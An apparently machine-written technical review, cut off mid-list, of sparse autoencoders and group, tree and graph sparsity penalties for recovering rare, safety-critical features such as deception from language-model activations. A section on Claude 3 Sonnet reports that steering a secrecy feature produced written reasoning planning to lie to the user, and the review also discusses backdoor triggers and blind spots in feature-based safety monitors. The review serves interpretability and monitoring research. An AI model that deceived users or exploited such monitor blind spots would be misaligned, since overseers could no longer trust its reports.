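# Structured sparsity priors for finding rare, safety-critical features in model activations

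## Rare features, sparse dictionaries and structured penalties

Sparse dictionary learning breaks a complicated signal into a few simple parts from a large learned collection, called a dictionary. Interpretability researchers apply it to a neural network's activations, the vectors of numbers the network computes as it processes text or images. They hope that some of the parts will represent things that matter to safety, such as deception. These parts may appear in only a tiny share of the data, and ordinary dictionaries often miss or distort them. Structured sparsity priors, a possible remedy from statistics, assume that certain parts tend to occur together, such as those in the same group, connected in a tree or neighbouring on a graph. It is still unclear whether this assumption makes rare parts easier to recover, and whether it imposes the researcher's own categories on the results.

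### Activations, features and superposition

At each layer, a network computes a vector, called the activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch. A feature is something the network itself represents in this vector, such as the fact that the text is in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activation extends along it.

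Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a theoretical reason to expect concepts to correspond to directions in activation space. They model text as the product of discrete hidden concepts and prove that, under certain conditions, training on next-token prediction makes activations roughly a linear function of the log probabilities of those concepts. One condition is that the text almost completely determines the concepts behind it. This condition looks doubtful for a speaker's concealed intent, which they mention as something the surface of a text may not reveal.

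A layer with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more features than that, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so reading one feature picks up interference from others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second is wrong only when both are active. If each is active independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, and the decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however small $p$ is. Sharing therefore causes the least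 error when features are rare, but recovering them accurately takes a nonlinear method.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual model for this recovery problem is

$$x = Dz + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the activation, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions (its atoms), and $z$ is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. Researchers observe only $x$ and have to estimate both $D$ and $z$. They also have to choose how many columns $D$ has, since nobody knows how many features the network represents.

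A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the estimation with a small network of its own. An encoder computes $z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = Dz + c$. Each coordinate of $z$ is a latent. The separate word is useful because a latent may or may not match a feature of the network. The original recipe minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

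The second term is the L1 penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied this method to a commercial language model, multiplied each $|z_i|$ by the length of its decoder column. Without that factor, training can lower the penalty and keep the same reconstruction by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns of $D$ to match.

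The L1 penalty has a known flaw. It charges for the size of a latent as well as for its being active, so the SAE systematically underestimates active latents, an effect called shrinkage. Most later variants change this part of the recipe:

- A Gated SAE separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its size, and penalises only the decision.
- A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $K$ largest latents on each token. BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, so that some tokens can use more latents than others.
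- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on their own, which already imposes a kind of hierarchy.

Dead latents, which stop firing and so stop learning, are also a problem in large dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents were dead in wide TopK dictionaries until Gao and colleagues added a second loss and a better initialization. With those changes, 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

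### Why a penalty is a prior

A sparsity penalty looks like a technical device, but it amounts to an assumption about how latents behave. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $p(z)$ be the probability of a set of coefficients before anyone has looked at $x$. By Bayes' rule, the most probable $z$ given $x$ is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 - \log p(z).$$

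The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. Let each latent independently follow a Laplace distribution, $p(z_i) \propto \exp(-|z_i|/b)$, which has a sharp peak at zero. Then $-\log p(z)$ is the L1 penalty $\sum_i |z_i|/b$ plus a constant. *Bayesian Regularization* (Polson and Sokolov, 2019) derives the same correspondence for regression, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/b$, so a narrower prior means a heavier penalty.

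A penalty on the number of active latents comes from a different prior, the spike-and-slab. Each latent is exactly zero with probability $1-\theta$ (the spike) and otherwise takes a value from a broad Gaussian (the slab). Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian l_0 Regularized Least Squares*, show that if $\theta$ is below one half and the slab is much wider than the noise, the most probable $z$ minimises

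$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)\|z\|_0,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. The factor in front of it is the price of switching on one latent, and it rises as $\theta$ falls. At a firing rate of one in a hundred the price is about $4.6\sigma^2$. At one in a million it is about $13.8\sigma^2$, three times as much. If latents really are independent, this is as it should be: a very rare latent ought to explain more of the activation before it switches on.

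In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) make this translation for the common SAEs. The support is the set of latents active on a token.

| SAE | What limits the active latents | Implied assumption about the support |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Penalty on total size | Every latent follows the same Laplace distribution, independently |
| TopK | Exactly $K$ per token | All sets of $K$ latents are equally likely |
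| BatchTopK | $K$ per token on average | The number varies; all sets of a given size are equally likely |
| JumpReLU | Penalty on the number | As for BatchTopK, but with no fixed average |

Under any of these priors, a latent for lying is no more likely to be active alongside a latent for secrecy than alongside one for a chemical element. The losses also treat each token as independent of its neighbours.

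More data does not correct a poor prior, because the penalty applies to every new token. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two clusters. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, even with unlimited data.

The Bayesian reading has limits. Polson and Sun point out that the posterior mode does not minimise expected squared error, and that a penalised solution can also be the posterior mean under a different prior. An SAE also computes $z$ in one pass through its encoder and does not solve the minimisation exactly. The prior is best taken as describing what the loss favours, not what the SAE's designers believed.

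### Structured sparsity

*Learning with Structured Sparsity* (Huang, Zhang and Metaxas, 2009) bases its alternative to ordinary sparsity on the premise that "not all sparse patterns are equally likely". It gives each possible support $F$ a code length $\text{cl}(F)$ in bits, short for likely supports and long for unlikely ones, subject to $\sum_F 2^{-\text{cl}(F)} \le 1$. The complexity of a support is its code length plus the number of units in it. Ordinary sparsity is the case where only the number of units matters.

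In a dictionary of 16,384 latents divided into 1,024 groups of 16, a token that activates three whole groups has 48 active latents. Huang and colleagues' ordinary code takes 720 bits to describe this support, and their group code takes 33. But the strict group code gives an infinite length to any support that includes only part of a group, so the saving depends on having the right groups. Huang and colleagues prove that a short code length makes a sparse signal easier to estimate from noisy data. However, they assume the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them, so the guarantee does not directly apply to SAEs.

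Three kinds of structure recur in this literature:

- Group penalties select or drop whole sets of units together, an idea that Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced to regression in 2006 as the group lasso.
- Tree penalties allow a unit to be active only if its parent is, and Rodolphe Jenatton, Julien Mairal, Guillaume Obozinski and Francis Bach brought them to dictionary learning around 2010.
- Graph penalties favour supports that hang together on a network of units, usually by charging for differences between neighbours, and Huang, Zhang and Metaxas gave an early general treatment of sparsity on a graph.

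The penalty formula gives a reason to expect a tree prior to help with rare features in particular. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, and only where a more general latent is active, which happens on one token in ten thousand. The rare latent then has a one-in-a-hundred chance of firing when the general one is active, so the penalty for switching it on there falls from $13.8\sigma^2$ to $4.6\sigma^2$, and a weaker trace in the activation is enough. But if the rare feature sometimes occurs without the general one, a tree prior makes those cases harder to detect or rules them out, and they might be the important ones for a safety monitor. Liu and colleagues report an early trial of an SAE with structured sparsity.

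### Safety-critical features and the Claude 3 Sonnet study

A feature is safety-critical if its activity is relevant to whether an AI system is about to cause harm or is hiding something from the people overseeing it. Deception, power-seeking and help with biological weapons are the standard examples. Another is situational awareness, a model's representation of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. These features matter because internal signals might distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only when it appears to be under observation, and behaviour alone may not.

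Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* study, published in May 2024, is the best-known search for such features. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The team found latents for treacherous turns, biding one's time, secrecy, seizing power and people misleading others, mostly by running targeted prompts and checking which latents activated.

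Some of these latents also affected behaviour. When the team held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, the model's written reasoning contained a plan to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget. Holding a latent for internal conflict at twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it.

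Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Their examples support the warning. The latent for biding time fired on film dialogue about revenge, and the one for treacherous turns fired on complaints about companies that win users over and then introduce advertising. Several latents under the heading "situational awareness" concern people who spy on others or suddenly feel uneasy, and have no evident link to a model's knowledge of its own situation. Betrayal is also a common subject in human writing, so finding latents for it is weak evidence that the same method would find something rare.

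The study also tested rare concepts directly, with less encouraging results. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each concept appeared in text with whether the dictionaries had a latent for it. The chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that threshold is near one in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

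A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of latents, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The SAE's training text also closely resembled the model's own, so a missing latent could mean either that the dictionary had missed a feature or that the model had never formed a distinct one. The team still thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than that layer contains.

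### Three meanings of "rare"

The London boroughs are rare in the simplest sense. They appear in the training text, but so seldom that a dictionary of ordinary size has no latent for them.

A feature can also be rare in deployment, active in perhaps one conversation in a million. Its frequency in deployment can differ from its frequency in the training text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on data without any transcripts in the chat format that Claude's users see, so a feature specific to such chats could be constantly active in deployment but absent from the dictionary's training data. Still, several of their latents fired reliably on chat prompts.

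The third meaning concerns dispositions. A model with a backdoor, a hidden instruction to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, always carries that disposition in its weights, but the matching feature may be active only when the phrase appears. If the phrase never occurs in the data, the activations may contain nothing to recover, in which case no penalty on latents can help. A sample that includes the feature may still be too small. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire for ten million tokens. By that test, a working latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens would be counted as dead more than a third of the time.

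A feature can also seem to be missing when the dictionary holds the information. In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one, so a latent for words beginning with S, for example, might not activate on "short". In splitting, one feature is divided among several latents. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had a single San Francisco latent, while its largest had eleven narrower ones. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), toy-model studies generally find that SAEs with no built-in structure recover the true directions under favourable conditions, and that absorption and splitting occur when some features are special cases of others.

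## Working out why a rare feature is missing

A rare feature can be missing from a dictionary for at least five reasons, and a structured penalty acts on only some of them. The training data may contain too few examples of the feature. The dictionary may have too few latents to assign one to the feature. Training may stop before a latent has learned the right direction. The feature may overlap so heavily with others that the encoder cannot pick it out. Or the dictionary may hold the feature in a distorted form, merged with another feature or hidden behind it.

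Before choosing among these, an analyst needs evidence that the network represents the feature at all. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to tell activations with the feature from activations without it. If the probe works on new text but no latent does, the dictionary has missed the feature. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because superposition can prevent a linear classifier from detecting a feature that the network does represent. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recovering a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model has about 4,000, which by this estimate is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

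| Cause | What should bring the feature back | What a structured penalty could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | New tokens that contain it | Stretch a small sample, if the structure is right |
| No latent to spare | More live latents | Very little, unless it reserves latents |
| Slow learning | More passes over the same tokens, or another optimiser | Very little |
| Interference | Better inference with the same dictionary | Help, if the encoder can use the context |
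| Merged or hidden | More latents if merged, a new objective if hidden | Help mainly in the hidden case |

### Too few examples

At a firing rate of $10^{-6}$, 50 million tokens contain about 50 examples of a feature, and 8 billion contain about 8,000. Both budgets are realistic. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and compared them with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, most of which were trained on 8 billion. The 50 examples may also be less informative than their number suggests, since they could all come from two or three documents.

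Nobody knows how many examples an SAE needs. The closest theory concerns older algorithms that alternate between estimating the coefficients and updating the directions. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, prove that two of these converge to the true dictionary from a good enough starting point, even when some atoms appear much more often than others. The number of training signals needed for their guarantee grows, up to logarithmic factors, with the inverse cube of the rarest atom's frequency. An atom ten times rarer could then need a thousand times more data, although ten times more would keep its number of examples constant. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the real requirement may be much lower.

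It is hard to establish that a feature is missing because the training data had too few examples of it, as a case from image models shows. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to labelled attributes in bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that match showed them. The paper's explanation is that so few images gave the SAE too little signal to learn a dedicated latent. That is plausible, but a shortage of latents or slow learning would have produced the same result.

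Adding fresh tokens while keeping the width fixed is the natural way to test whether the sample was too small, though it can fail to reveal a shortage of data. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the data in a synthetic problem with 100 features, a classical dictionary-learning method's recovery score rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The SAEs did not match that method however much data they had. So if new tokens fail to bring a feature back, the old sample may still have been too small, with something else wrong as well.

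### No latent to spare

Suppose a feature fires with probability $p$ and magnitude $m$, at right angles to everything else in the dictionary. Without a latent, the SAE leaves an error of $m^2$ on each token where the feature is active. With one, under an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best coefficient is $m - \lambda/2$, and the loss on those tokens falls by $(m - \lambda/2)^2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

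$$p\,(m - \lambda/2)^2 \approx p\,m^2$$

when $\lambda$ is small compared with $m$. A feature with a rate of $10^{-6}$ and a magnitude of 10 therefore saves about $10^{-4}$, while one with a rate of $10^{-3}$ and a magnitude of 1 saves about $10^{-3}$. The rare feature would need to be about 32 times as strong as the common one just to draw level. Nothing in this sum reflects how much the feature matters to safety.

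*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) presents a model of SAE training in which the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most frequent features, if all features have the same magnitude and each needs one latent. This fits the frequency threshold seen in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

A dictionary may also miss rare features because it uses too many latents on a common one. Some features vary along a curve or surface, such as a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by covering the curve with ever more latents, each responding to a narrow part of it. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most frequent feature behaves like this, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. They leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime. In their toy experiments,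 extra latents soon stopped helping when the points varied in length as well as angle, as real features may well do.

An SAE can also have far fewer usable latents than the analyst asked for. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same SAE recipe left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. The cause is a large average offset in the activations, which can be seen before training starts. Latents that point away from this offset never fire. An analyst who suspects a shortage should count the live latents first, then widen the dictionary and see whether the feature appears.

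A structured penalty helps little here. At best, it removes the whole penalty for activating the rare latent, which raises the resulting reduction in training loss from $p(m-\lambda/2)^2$ to $pm^2$. In the example, $pm^2$ is still $10^{-4}$, well below the reduction from the common feature at any moderate $\lambda$. To change this order, a design would have to reserve latents for part of a tree, or for a group, regardless of how much they reduce the loss.

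### Slow learning

Even with a latent available and thousands of examples, the latent may not get there in time. Take a latent that fires exactly when its feature does, always with value 1. Let $\phi$ be its decoder column and $\phi^*$ the correct one. Half the squared error has gradient $\phi - \phi^*$ on tokens where the feature is active and zero elsewhere, so the average gradient is

$$p\,(\phi - \phi^*).$$

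Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1 - \eta p$, so halving the error takes a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta p)$. Raising $\eta$ enough to fix this would make the decoder columns of the most frequent latents overshoot and diverge.

Vafaii and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole dictionary. If the $i$-th most frequent of $K$ features has a firing rate proportional to $i^{-a}$ (a Zipf law with exponent $a$), the slowest direction takes at least $K^a$ times as long as the fastest to shrink its error by the same fraction. For $K = 16{,}384$ and $a = 0.5$, that is at least 128 times as long. Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This narrows the gap, but the local condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature, is still at least $K^{a/2}$,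 or about 11 for the same $K$ and $a$.

Real gaps are probably much larger. Both bounds depend on the ratio of the highest firing rate to the lowest, and the bound for Adam uses the square root of that ratio. If one feature fires on a tenth of tokens and another on one token in a million, the ratio is 100,000 and its square root is about 316.

The bounds rest on restrictive assumptions. For plain gradient descent, Vafaii and colleagues fix one batch of data and freeze the coefficients, whereas a real SAE trains on a new batch and changes its coefficients at every step. For Adam, they assume that the true coefficients are known and independent, and freeze the denominator at its value at the solution. The bounds describe how fast a decoder improves locally and do not predict total training time. In a real run with batches of 2,048 tokens, a feature with a rate of $10^{-6}$ appears in about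 one batch in 490, and Adam's running averages decay in between.

Work on language models gives independent support. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a linear model that predicts each word from the one before. The curvatures of its loss are exactly the word frequencies. With ordinary Zipf frequencies ($a = 1$), the number of steps needed for an accurate model grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size under gradient descent, but with the square root of vocabulary size under sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam. Their predictions match training runs on real text with a 32,000-token vocabulary.

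*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) gives a more optimistic result, proving that sign descent learns rare and common classes equally fast in a simplified classification problem. But the proof assumes that every step uses the exact average gradient, to which a rare class always contributes. With small batches, a rare feature's gradient is zero on most steps and occasionally large. Its mean is proportional to the feature's frequency $p$, and its root-mean-square size is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. Adam divides the mean by the root-mean-square size, so the feature's average update is still proportional to $\sqrt{p}$.

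To separate slow learning from a lack of examples, an analyst can make more passes over the same tokens, which adds updates but no new examples. Duplicating only the documents that contain the feature would not identify the cause if it succeeded, because it raises the firing rate and so also makes a latent for the feature more worthwhile. A structured penalty can at most help the latent fire on every token where its feature is present, and it cannot raise $p$. Vafaii and colleagues instead propose dividing the firing rate out of the update.

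### Interference from overlapping features

The previous calculation assumed that the latent fires at the right moments. This is difficult for the usual encoder when features overlap, because the encoder computes only one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates (a projection) for each latent.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with rain, which wets the lawn and the roof, and a sprinkler, which wets only the lawn. Each has a prior probability of 0.1. The two wetness readings represent the activation, and the two causes represent features with overlapping directions, $(2,3)$ for rain and $(2,0)$ for the sprinkler. Suppose the lawn reading is 2, which either cause alone would produce. If the roof reading is 1.5, halfway between dry and wet, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 0.292. If the roof reading is 3, the probability of rain rises to 0.961 and that of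 the sprinkler falls to 0.033, although the lawn is just as wet, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

A single projection cannot reproduce this behaviour. With noise of unit variance, the log odds of the sprinkler change with the readings $x$ in the direction

$$\phi_s + \big[\sigma(a_r - W) - \sigma(a_r)\big]\,\phi_r,$$

where $\phi_s$ and $\phi_r$ are the two features' directions, $W$ is their inner product, $a_r$ is the log odds of rain if the sprinkler is off, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When rain is almost certain or almost ruled out, the bracket is close to zero and further roof evidence hardly matters. In between, a wetter roof counts strongly against the sprinkler. The correct weight on the roof relative to the lawn therefore depends on the readings, but a projection fixes it once and for all. The best single-projection encoder that Vafaii and colleagues could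 fit gave the sprinkler 0.139 with the ambiguous roof, less than half the right answer, and 0.064 with the wet one, almost double.

The proof covers any latent whose direction is neither orthogonal nor parallel to that of some other feature. It applies to ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, standard Gated SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once their threshold is fixed. It doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on all the others, but this doesn't show that TopK is exact. The proof also doesn't quantify the error, which can be negligible when the directions overlap only slightly.

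Small errors matter more for rare features. If a feature occurs on one token in a million and interference activates its latent on one other token in 100,000, about ten out of eleven of the latent's activations are false alarms.

Interference between features can also keep a latent from firing. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive the best solution for a simplified SAE and work through a case with three features of strength 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, where the second and third share one dimension with opposite signs. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears. They also show that the problem goes away when all features are extremely sparse, because then hardly any two are active together. A rare feature among common ones is not protected in this way, because the common features may well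 be active when it fires.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues provide a useful test of whether the encoder is the problem. They keep a trained SAE's decoder and replace its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse-coding problem afresh for each activation. If recovery improves a lot, the encoder was the problem. In their synthetic experiments it barely improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. With the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations of features, even with 10,000 features. Single-projection encoders do limit recovery, but poor directions limited it more in these experiments. The main experiments vary the number of features, how many are active at once and the amount of data, but not how rare a particular feature is, so the relative importance of the two problems could differ for a rare feature.

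A structured prior could add context. If the sprinkler's timer is known to be on, so that the sprinkler's prior probability is 0.5, its probability given the ambiguous readings rises from 0.292 to 0.79. An active parent latent or group could provide the same kind of context as the timer. But a penalty used only in training does not give the encoder a second projection, so the encoder also needs some way to use the context when it computes the latent.

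### Merged with, or hidden behind, another feature

When a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated features a latent each, it tends to blend them. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The second feature fired only when the first did, on 20% of the first's tokens. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second. They call this hedging, and it happens because representing both features imperfectly gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove it, since the blended latent fires no more often than one that represents only the first feature.

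For a very rare feature, the blend would be almost invisible in the decoder. The best single direction for data like these gives the second feature a weight of roughly $q/(1-q)$ relative to the first, where $q$ is the share of the first feature's tokens on which the second is also active. At $q = 0.01$ that is about 1%, which an analyst would take for noise.

Absorption and hedging need different remedies, and Chanin and colleagues list signs that distinguish them. Hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike and gets worse in narrow dictionaries, whereas absorption affects them differently and gets worse in wide ones. To measure hedging, they add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training it alongside an unextended copy, and check whether the old decoder columns have moved along the new latents' directions. On Gemma-2-2B they found much less hedging in wider dictionaries, but still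 some at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

Adding latents is therefore the first thing to try for a merged feature, but neither that nor better training solves absorption, because the objective itself favours it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in an optimal dictionary under the L1 objective, no latent is active only when another is. Suppose one latent represents deception and a second, active only when the first is, represents deceiving an overseer. This pair would violate that condition even if the network represented both features in exactly that way. Keeping such a pair requires changing the objective, which a tree penalty does by making the second latent depend on the first.

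## Penalties that switch latents on and off in groups

A group penalty penalizes a set of latents jointly, so the set tends to switch on or off as a whole. This makes a weak latent easier to detect when stronger members of its group are active, and harder to detect when it is active alone. Whether the penalty helps a rare feature depends on which latents share its group.

### The group lasso

The group lasso replaces the L1 penalty with

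$$\lambda \sum_g w_g \|z_g\|_2,$$

where $z_g$ contains the coefficients of group $g$, $\|z_g\|_2$ is their length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and $w_g$ is a weight. If every group has one member and a weight of 1, this is the L1 penalty again.

The effect is easiest to see when the dictionary's directions are at right angles. Let $u_g$ be the coefficients that would fit the activation best without any penalty. Adding the penalty to half the squared error changes them to

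$$z_g = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda w_g}{\|u_g\|_2}\right) u_g.$$

This rule is the block soft-threshold. If the group's length is below the threshold $\lambda w_g$, every member becomes zero. Otherwise all members shrink by the same proportion. The L1 penalty instead shrinks each coefficient separately by $\lambda$ and sets those with magnitude below $\lambda$ to zero.

Suppose a group of two latents has $u = (1.4, 4.8)$, which has length 5, and the threshold is 2. The group rule multiplies both coefficients by $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$ and gives $(0.84, 2.88)$. The coordinate rule gives $(0, 2.8)$. The group rule keeps the weak latent nonzero only because the strong latent brings the group's length above the threshold.

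The usual weight is the square root of the group's size, as in *Sharp Oracle Inequalities for Square Root Regularization* (2015). The length of a group that contains only noise grows with the square root of its size, so without this weight large groups would switch on by chance. But the weight also raises the threshold for a latent that fires alone, from 2 to about 2.83 in a group of two. If one latent has a strength of 2.5 and the other is silent, the group rule erases the active latent, although the coordinate rule would keep it.

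The sparse-group lasso combines both penalties. *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of Sparse Group LASSO via Approximate Message Passing Algorithm* (2021) derives its rule, which applies the coordinate threshold first, then the group threshold to what remains. With the total penalty of 2 split evenly between the two parts, both weak latents narrowly remain nonzero.

| Rule | Weak latent in strong company, $u = (1.4, 4.8)$ | Latent alone, $u = (2.5, 0)$ |
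|---|---|---|
| Coordinate, threshold 2 | (0, 2.8) | (0.5, 0) |
| Group, threshold 2 | (0.84, 2.88) | (0.5, 0) |
| Group with square-root weight, threshold 2.83 | (0.61, 2.08) | (0, 0) |
| Sparse-group, half of each | (0.25, 2.39) | (0.09, 0) |

### What grouping does to a rare feature

With the square-root weight, a group switches on when the root-mean-square strength of its members exceeds $\lambda$. A latent that fires alone in a group of 16 therefore needs four times the strength it would under the L1 penalty.

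If a rare feature belongs to a common group and always occurs with other members, the group is already on when the feature appears, so even a faint trace of the feature is kept. Noise is kept too, because the rule shrinks small coefficients in an active group without setting them to zero. If the group is active on one token in a hundred and the feature on one in a million, the feature's latent will be nonzero on nearly all of the group's tokens, and only one in 10,000 of those activations will be genuine. An analyst would have to set a second threshold on the latent's size. The coordinate part of the sparse-group lasso applies such a threshold during training, but it also removes the faintest traces of the feature.

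When the same feature occurs without the rest of its group, it has to clear the fourfold threshold, which could be a serious problem for a safety monitor. For example, a latent for deceiving an overseer might share a group with latents for secrecy and betrayal in fiction. It would then be hardest to detect in a technical context where none of the others fire.

A group can also be rare as a whole. If several uncommon signs of deception tend to occur together, a strong one can bring the weaker ones above the threshold. This is the most promising case, but the analyst has to know which latents belong together, or learn it from very few examples.

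The remaining option is to give the rare feature its own group. The ordinary coordinate rule then applies to it, so grouping provides no benefit.

### When groups reduce the data needed

Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, work out when the trade pays off. They consider a signal with $s$ nonzero coefficients out of $p$, and suppose that $g$ of the $m$ groups, with $k$ members in total, cover all the nonzero ones. Under conditions on the noise and on how much the directions overlap, the squared error of the two methods is at most of the order of

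$$\text{group lasso: } \frac{k + g\ln(m/\eta)}{n}, \qquad \text{L1: } \frac{s\ln(p/\eta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements and $\eta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With the L1 penalty, each active coefficient has to stand out from the noise in all $p$ of them, which costs a logarithm every time. The group lasso pays one logarithm per group, but it also pays for every member of an active group, whether or not that member is part of the signal.

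In the earlier example of 16,384 latents in 1,024 groups of 16, with $\eta = 0.01$ and constants ignored, three full groups give a numerator of about 83 for the group lasso and 687 for L1. If the same 48 active latents are scattered over 48 groups, the group lasso's numerator rises to about 1,322, nearly twice that of L1. It is also about twice that of L1 when only a single latent is active. The two numerators are equal when about two of the 16 latents in each active group belong to the signal, so the groups do not have to be perfect.

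Huang and Zhang estimate one signal with known directions, and the "measurements" are the $n$ values observed for that signal. In an SAE, these values are the coordinates of a single activation, so $n$ is the width of the network's layer. The theory therefore implies that correct groups make it easier to separate overlapping features on each token, but not that an SAE can learn the directions from fewer tokens, which a feature with only 50 examples would need.

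Their simulations agree with the theory. With 64 nonzero coefficients out of 512, 192 measurements and correct groups of four, the group lasso had a relative error of 0.042, against 0.344 for L1. When they used groups of 16 with only a quarter of each active group nonzero, the group lasso's error rose to 0.669, while L1's changed little, to 0.362.

Another simulation is directly relevant to isolating a rare feature. It used 64 groups, half with one member and half large. When only single-member groups were active, the group lasso did worse than L1. Huang and Zhang explain that this is because the method favours large groups, and they argue that adjusting the weights does not solve the problem.

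### Block-sparse featurizers

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026), from a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies group sparsity to neural networks for a somewhat different purpose. Each group represents one feature that needs several dimensions, rather than a family of related features. For example, the orientation of a curve varies around a circle, which needs at least two dimensions, so an ordinary SAE tends to spread it over many latents.

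Their model treats an activation as a sum of a few contributions, each from a low-dimensional subspace:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \text{noise}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of active blocks, the rows of $D_g$ are the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ gives the position within the block. If each block is independently active with probability $\pi$ and its position is uniform over a ball of volume $V$, the most probable code pays a price of

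$$\sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right)$$

for each active block. This is the spike-and-slab price from before, charged once per block. For a block active on one token in a million, the part due to rarity is $13.8\sigma^2$. Three independent latents at the same rate would pay it three times. The derivation gives every block the same $\pi$, however, so it describes no difference between rare and common blocks.

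Minimising this objective exactly is too hard in general, so Fel and colleagues offer three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- The Vanilla version computes all the blocks with a linear encoder and keeps the $k$ with the greatest length.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the top $k$, but makes the directions within each block orthogonal and uses the decoder, transposed and rescaled, as the encoder.
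- The Group Lasso version applies the block soft-threshold, with a learned threshold for each block, and adds the penalty on block lengths to the loss.

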